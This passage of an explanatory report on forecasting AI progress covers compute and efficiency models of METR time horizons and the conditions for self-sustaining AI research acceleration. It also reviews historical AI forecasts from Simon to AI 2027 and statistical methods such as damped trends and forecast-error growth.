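If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency grows 3.5-fold, the natural logarithms of these factors are 1.39 and 1.25. Their sum times 0.454 is 1.20, so the horizon grows 3.3-fold a year and doubles every 7 months. This agrees with METR's long-run trend, but partly because the researchers derived the efficiency figure of 3.5 from METR's data. The 95% interval for that figure runs from about 2 to 37.

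The next table shows what the same equation gives when growth slows.

| Growth in compute per year | Growth in efficiency per year | Doubling time of the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3.5× | 7 months |
| 2× | 3.5× | 9 months |
| 2× | 1.9× | 14 months |
| None | 3.5× | 15 months |

The second row assumes that research on algorithms continues at full speed when compute growth slows. In the third row, the slowdown halves both growth rates. Whitfill and colleagues expect the third result, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. If A is algorithmic efficiency and E is compute for experiments, they assume

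dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) · E^λ

Dividing by A shows that efficiency's growth rate is proportional to E^λ/A^β. The rate falls as A rises, because the easy ideas have gone, and rises with E. It stays constant when A grows λ/β times as fast as E, so halving the growth rate of compute eventually halves that of efficiency. When the researchers added human labour to the equation, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

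Under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, the model predicts that AI systems will complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. They reach 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend suggests. This second delay is longer because the 80% milestone comes later, so more of the progress happens after compute growth slows. If the levelling off among the largest models is real, both delays are longer still.

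Local opposition, as well as money, could limit compute. Cunningham and colleagues report that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

The model of horizons and compute doesn't easily explain the faster pace since 2024. It assumes that horizons grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025, proportional to the growth of compute, so a faster pace without faster growth in compute doesn't fit. If compute grows fivefold a year, efficiency would have to grow about a hundredfold a year to match METR's doubling time of 89 days since 2024. The highest estimate Cunningham and colleagues list for efficiency growth is tenfold, which gives a doubling time of nearly five months.

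One explanation for the gap is that γ rose when models learned to reason. The estimate of 0.45 comes from older kinds of model, so it would miss that rise. Becker suggests another explanation, that METR's tasks increasingly resemble the training tasks. Either way, the equation is more useful for showing how a compute slowdown affects research than for predicting exact dates.

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), expects limits on compute to slow the growth of time horizons only somewhat, because developers would invest more in algorithms. It also says AI will probably take over a substantial part of AI research once horizons reach tens of hours. Whitfill and colleagues assume in their model that this has no runaway effect. Becker has since become less worried about compute, and *Straight lines on graphs* says he is inclined to think that models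 will reach remarkable milestones before any slowdown has time to matter.

### When AI research can sustain its own acceleration

If AI systems do AI research, improving them also increases the amount of research they can do. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether this feedback could keep accelerating progress on a fixed stock of hardware. Its toy model starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is efficient enough to run two such researchers on the same machine.

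What happens next depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find. If the second doubling needs 6 papers and the third needs 18, the doublings take 3 months and then 4.5 months, so progress slows. If they need only 3 papers and then 4.5, they take 1.5 months and then about 1.1 months. In the toy model, software would then become infinitely efficient 8 months after the start, so some physical limit would have to stop the process before that.

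The return to research, r, is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles once. Each new doubling of software then needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, but has twice as many researchers to do it. It therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long, and progress keeps accelerating if

r > 1

Forethought collected estimates of r from several fields: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for Boolean satisfiability. After allowing for improvements left out of these figures, it guessed a range of 1 to 4 for AI software. But the estimates come from periods when hardware was also improving, which may have made discoveries easier. With hardware held constant, its range falls to about 0.5 to 2.

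Within that range, progress could either slow down or speed up. If the first doubling takes one month and r is 0.5, the next three take 2, 4 and 8 months. If r is 2, each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the last, and the toy model reaches infinity in under three and a half months. Long training runs could also slow the process, although more efficient methods would make the runs shorter.

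The calculation assumes that AI has completely replaced human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cover the present situation, in which it only helps them. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

r × e × c > 1

Here e is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point of AI capability, and c is the number of points gained from a given proportional increase in algorithmic efficiency. (In Forethought's case, doubling efficiency doubles the number of researchers, so e × c = 1 and only r matters.)

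They set r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The relation between Epoch AI's index and training compute gives c ≈ 6.5, so doubling efficiency is worth about 4.5 points. The condition then requires e to be above 1/6.5, or 0.15, which means a one-point gain on the index would have to make research at least 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. If nearly all of that gain came between the two models, productivity rose about 9% per point, since 1.09^16 is about 4. Like the other staff estimates, the fourfold figure is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is currently too weak to sustain itself, though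 it appears to be strengthening.

The conclusion depends on two uncertain choices. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as the highest estimate suggests, while research inputs still triple, r rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which the 9% would exceed. The 9% is also an average. If the first 8 points brought no productivity gain and the last 8 brought all of it, the recent effect would be 19% a point. Both changes favour acceleration, while correcting the engineers' estimate downwards would count against it.

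Feedback below the threshold can still raise the pace. With the central figures, r × e × c is about 0.56, so a 1% gain in efficiency eventually leads to another 0.56%, then 0.31%, and so on. The total is 1%/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3%. AI could therefore more than double the effect of people's research effort without making progress self-sustaining. If the number of people and the amount of compute stopped increasing, progress would gradually slow.

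Feedback above the threshold could also be temporary, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training has two steps, each using 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only the second. Making that step ten times more efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55. Another tenfold improvement cuts it only to 50.5, because the first step still uses 50. Such spurts seem likely, since AI may be quickest to improve steps whose results are easy to check. The resulting models could also improve mainly at programming and mathematics.

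### How much depends on one parameter

Forecasts from the AI Futures Project's model depend heavily on a factor that sets how hard each doubling of the coding time horizon is compared with the last. At 1, each doubling is as hard as the last, and below 1, each is easier. With the model's default settings, raising the factor from 0.92 to 1 delays the forecast arrival of superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. Under another set of assumptions, raising it from 0.85 to 1 delays the arrival from December 2027 to November 2034.

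The main argument for a factor below 1 is that an AI able to do everything people do would, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, have an infinite time horizon. With a constant doubling time, the horizon would never become infinite, so growth must speed up at some point before such an AI exists.

That holds if models fail at long tasks because they lack some skill that they could eventually learn. If they fail because of occasional random errors that they can't correct, the horizon stays finite unless the error rate falls to zero. A model with a 0.1% chance of making a fatal error at each step has a 50% chance of finishing a task of 693 steps. Halving the error rate doubles that length to 1,386 steps. METR's long tasks have more steps than its short ones and are also harder, so its results don't easily separate the two causes of failure.

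Estimating the factor would take a long time even with a complete record of task lengths. Suppose, more simply than in the AI Futures model, that the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 0.92 times as long as the one before. The horizon would become infinite after 62.5 months, while with a factor of 1 it would have doubled only 12.5 times by then. But the first three doublings would take 13.8 months instead of 15, and a single unusually good model could easily produce that difference.

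## Forecasts made during earlier surges, and how they turned out

Since the 1950s, researchers have used AI's recent progress to forecast its future, and many of the dates they gave have passed. The most famous forecasts greatly overestimated progress, but some recent ones, especially about test scores, underestimated it.

### Chess, theorems and general intelligence, 1957 to 1970

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon gave a lecture in Pittsburgh that he had written with Allen Newell. In *Heuristic Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell (1958) predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued. They also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements.

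Simon and Newell based their ten-year deadline on a handful of programs and on how fast the research was moving. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) lists the programs in a long quotation. One learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, one found proofs of theorems, one played fairly good checkers, and several handled the basics of chess. Simon and Newell admitted that there were still very few such programs.

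Simon and Newell missed their ten-year deadline for chess by 30 years if we count Deep Blue's win in 1997, or by 39 if we count the first program rated above the best human. Chess programs kept improving, by about 50 Elo points a year over most of that time, but reaching the top in ten years would have taken about five times that pace. No chess program had a rating in 1957, so Simon and Newell couldn't measure how fast programs were improving or how far they had to go. The theorem they predicted took almost as long, until a program proved the Robbins conjecture in 1996, which had been open since the 1930s.

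Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traced many early forecasts to their original sources and found that popular accounts often exaggerate them. In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. This technical claim was badly wrong, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment.

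Marvin Minsky wrote in his 1967 book that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. That forecast failed on any ordinary meaning of "a generation". A 1970 article in *Life* magazine attributed a more extreme forecast to Minsky, that a machine would have average human intelligence in three to eight years. He denied having said it, and another researcher accused the reporter of inventing quotations, so the *Life* forecast shouldn't count as evidence.

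In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which gives a range of 1972 to 1989. By 1970 he expected a machine far more intelligent than any person around 1994, give or take ten years. The two milestones differ slightly, but over those 11 years his central date had moved 15 years later, from 1979 to 1994.

### Collections of forecasts

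Famous failed forecasts are a biased sample, because people are more likely to repeat a forecast that turned out to be absurd. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. Experts contradicted each other, and their predictions looked much like those of non-experts and past predictions that had failed. The most common forecast was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. If people give that answer in every decade, it is weak evidence of when AI will arrive.

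The database has its own biases. It came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* finds only six predictions from before 1980, and the people who made them probably expected AI sooner than later forecasters did. People who make public statements also give earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys. The collection contains far fewer independent opinions than forecasts. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in one version came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

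A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists gives a better idea of what ordinary researchers thought. Some 27% expected computers to show adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* concludes that the respondents were apparently more pessimistic than the six early public forecasters, and not much more optimistic than researchers in modern surveys. Simon's and Minsky's failed forecasts are therefore weak evidence that the whole field was overconfident.

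It is also hard to calculate how often long-range forecasts fail. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that many are too vague to score, and that the information needed to check even the precise ones may be hard to find.

### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

The surge of the 1980s brought commercial success. The expert system XCON was saving Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, and the United States and Britain responded with their own programmes. Muehlhauser quotes an estimate that the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

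He thinks most of the excitement was about useful programs for narrow jobs. The collection he examined has only three individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, and all three extrapolated computing power rather than the success of expert systems.

Some AI researchers doubted the surge while it was happening. In 1984 Minsky and Roger Schank argued that expert systems mostly used 20-year-old programming techniques that had become practical because computers were cheaper. If so, the boom was closer to a one-off gain than to faster progress in AI methods. The same year, Drew McDermott warned that excessive expectations could end in an "AI winter".

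The market for expert systems collapsed within a few years. The Fifth Generation project's main phase ended in 1992 with parallel computers that ran logic programs quickly but couldn't converse or translate as its planners had hoped. Rapid sales growth had shown that expert systems were useful for some jobs, but not that the same methods would work for others.

### Self-driving cars

In 2004 DARPA held a desert race for driverless vehicles, and the best entrant covered less than 8 miles of a course more than 140 miles long. The next year, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. After several more years of progress, carmakers made forecasts. In 2013 Nissan, under Carlos Ghosn, promised self-driving cars by 2020. In 2016 Ford's chief executive, Mark Fields, promised a car without a steering wheel for ride-hailing services by 2021. Neither company met its deadline.

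The forecasts were more wrong about where the cars would work than about whether the technology was possible. Waymo, which began as a Google project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020 and later expanded to other cities. A private car that can drive itself almost anywhere is much harder to build, because it has to handle a greater number of rare situations. American roads have about one death per 80 million miles driven, so finishing a 132-mile course is very little evidence that a car is safe enough.

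Ghosn and Fields appear in Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026), a list of 29 failed forecasts. The list includes only failures, so we can't use it to estimate what share of forecasts fail.

### Dreyfus's objection

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised early AI forecasts in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. He argued that success on a simple version of a task doesn't show that the same method will work on the hard version. Someone who climbs a tree gets closer to the moon, but can't get there by climbing higher trees. Muehlhauser judges that Dreyfus was largely correct about the AI methods of the 1960s, for roughly the right reasons.

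Dreyfus was less reliable about what computers could do in general. Muehlhauser notes that Dreyfus often said a task was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with the symbolic methods of the time. Taken literally, many of those claims were wrong, because neural networks running on digital computers later learned to recognise objects and translate text.

Dreyfus also underestimated chess programs. He thought strong play depended on a sense of the whole position that step-by-step search couldn't supply. In 1967 he lost to MIT's Mac Hack, and programs that relied heavily on search eventually beat every human player. His objection was a good reason to doubt that a method would keep working, but it was no help in predicting when the method would stop, and search went on improving chess programs for decades.

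Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made a more balanced forecast in 1963. He expected remarkable advances over the next ten or twenty years from programs that search with rules of thumb, but nothing spectacular from simulated nerve cells in that time. He also warned that forecasts are often too conservative because people tend to extrapolate along a straight line while technology grows exponentially.

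### Forecasts that were too low

Shannon's warning applies to several recent expert panels. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments) underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of reading long texts. In 2026 the institute said recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

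A median can hide strong disagreement, though. The superforecasters' median forecast for the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, was low, but a quarter of them expected AI to score at least 60% by 2030.

Experts have also underestimated progress in some areas while overestimating it in others. Levermore (2023) compared forecasts from a 2016 expert survey with what had happened by early 2023. He judged that AI had progressed faster than the experts expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in robotics and playing games.

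A survey by the AI Digest is a cleaner test because it asked for exact values at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts of 421 people with the results. The last column below divides the actual gain by the forecast gain, so a value above 1 means the forecast was too low.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Actual gain / forecast gain |
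|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.3 |

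The starting values for three of the tests include results from OpenAI's o3 that some forecasters may not have seen. The revenue forecast also started from an old figure for OpenAI, and Epoch AI estimates that the correct one was about $6.4 billion. Even if that had tripled, at the high end of what many forecasters expected, revenue would have reached only $19.2 billion.

Half of these forecasters thought that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, yet the group's median forecast was too high on only one of the five benchmarks. One participant reviewed her own forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence and found them somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. The results support extrapolating benchmark scores one year ahead, but they don't show whether the same people are right about 2030.

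### How AI 2027 has done so far

In *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI fully automates programming in early 2027 and far surpasses people by the end of that year. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, says the timeline was close to the lead author's median estimate when writing began.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, the 21 months from the scenario's publication to the start of 2027 would take 32 months, and the events it predicts for 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in compute and staff moves those events to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

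The figure of 65% combines very different results. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the forecast. The figure also depends on how the predictions are weighted. A simple average of the 15 predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%. The graders averaged over categories instead because seven of the 15 predictions are about compute, which they thought would otherwise have too much influence.

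METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the team's April 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the path the team originally published, which contained an error. The central path is superexponential, so a close match in its first year is little evidence that later years will match. On that path, the horizon reaches about three working weeks by the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an 80% horizon of 72 minutes, so the horizon would have to double about every 50 days to reach that length. METR's current tasks are too short to measure a horizon that long.

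The forecasters moved their dates later during 2025 but have since moved them earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the lead author's median forecast for automated programming moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made the project's timelines slightly shorter again.

### Damped trends

General forecasting research offers a compromise between extending a recent trend for ever and assuming it will stop. In 1985 Everette Gardner and Ed McKenzie proposed damping the trend, so that it fades a little with each step. The forecast h years ahead is

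ŷ(h) = ℓ + b(φ + φ² + … + φ^h)

where ℓ is the current level, b is the current slope per year, and φ (phi) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the trend fades. If φ is 1, the forecast is an ordinary straight line.

Suppose an index stands at 165 and is rising by 15 points a year. With φ = 0.8, it gains 12 points in the first year, 9.6 in the second and 7.7 in the third.

| Years ahead | Straight line | φ = 0.9 | φ = 0.8 |
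|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 178.5 | 177 |
| 2 | 195 | 190.7 | 186.6 |
| 3 | 210 | 201.6 | 194.3 |

The damped forecasts have a limit, ℓ + bφ/(1 − φ). With φ = 0.8, the forecast for the index never passes 225. In tests on large collections of business and economic series, damped trends have often been more accurate than straight lines, especially over longer periods. Many real trends fade, and when one doesn't, mild damping adds little error over a short period.

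Damping would have made forecasts of recent ECI scores too low. A forecaster who started from the reasoning models' 137.3 in September 2024, and already knew their later slope of 14 points a year, would have predicted 157.5 for September 2026 with φ = 0.8. The straight line gives 165.3, close to GPT-6 Astra's 166. But this is only one series over two years, so we can't infer from it how AI trends usually behave. Strong damping would, for example, have greatly improved forecasts based on OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time for compute.

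### How forecast errors grow

A forecast also needs a margin of error. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived one from a simple model of technological change:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of a technology's cost, μ is its average yearly change, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. Each shock changes y permanently. To forecast τ years ahead, we add τ times the average of the last m yearly changes to the current y.

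Two things can go wrong:

1. The estimated average change has a variance of K²/m. Using it for τ years multiplies the error by τ, so the variance becomes τ²K²/m.
2. New shocks arrive in each of the τ years, which adds a variance of τK².

Adding them gives

variance of the forecast error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

If K is estimated from the same m changes, the expected squared error, in units of the estimated K², is larger by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3). This correction works only if m is greater than 3.

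Farmer and Lafond tested the method on 53 technologies, from transistors to beer, by pretending not to know the later data. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each from only five past changes. Errors grew much as the formula predicts as the forecasts reached further ahead, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. Shocks tended to be followed by others in the same direction, and allowing for this brought the predicted errors close to the actual ones. Forecasts also improved with longer records, even though some technologies had clear breaks in their trends.

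A forecaster who believes the trend in AI progress broke recently has to discard most of the record. The next table compares the typical error (the square root of the variance) after two years of data with the error after 16 years.

| Years ahead | Two years since the break | Sixteen years of steady data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2K | 1.0K |
| 2 | 2.0K | 1.5K |
| 3 | 2.7K | 1.9K |
| 5 | 4.2K | 2.6K |
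| 10 | 7.7K | 4.0K |

For the index that gains 15 points a year, if K is 3 points, the expected gain over three years is 45 points, with a 95% range of 29 to 61. The strongly damped forecast, a gain of 29.3 points, is just inside that range.

Two yearly changes are too few to estimate K, so the value of 3 must come from another source. Splitting the two years into eight quarters makes it possible to estimate K but adds no information about the slope, which depends only on the first and last values. If the quarterly changes show the same amount of noise, the range widens to 26–64 points because K is now uncertain too.

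If the break is real, it still makes sense to use only the short record since the break, because uncertainty about the new slope adds about 6 points of error at three years, whereas an old slope that was 7 points a year too low would add 21. If the apparent break was only noise, discarding the older data makes the forecast worse.

The result depends mostly on K. For transistors, one of the steadier technologies in Farmer and Lafond's data, K was about half the yearly change. The same ratio here would make K 7.5 points and give a range of 5 to 85 points for the three-year gain. The comparison is loose, because index points aren't logarithms of cost. The public index has also risen more smoothly since 2024 than this K would imply, but that is only two years, and the next three may be less smooth.

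Forecasts based on inputs may not provide an independent check on forecasts based on dates. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on how much of a product manufacturers had made. When one method was too optimistic, the other usually was too, by a similar amount.

More data will help only up to a point. With five years of data after the break instead of two, the typical error in a three-year forecast falls from 2.7K to 2.2K. Even if we knew the slope exactly, the error would still be 1.7K, because we can't predict the shocks of the next three years.
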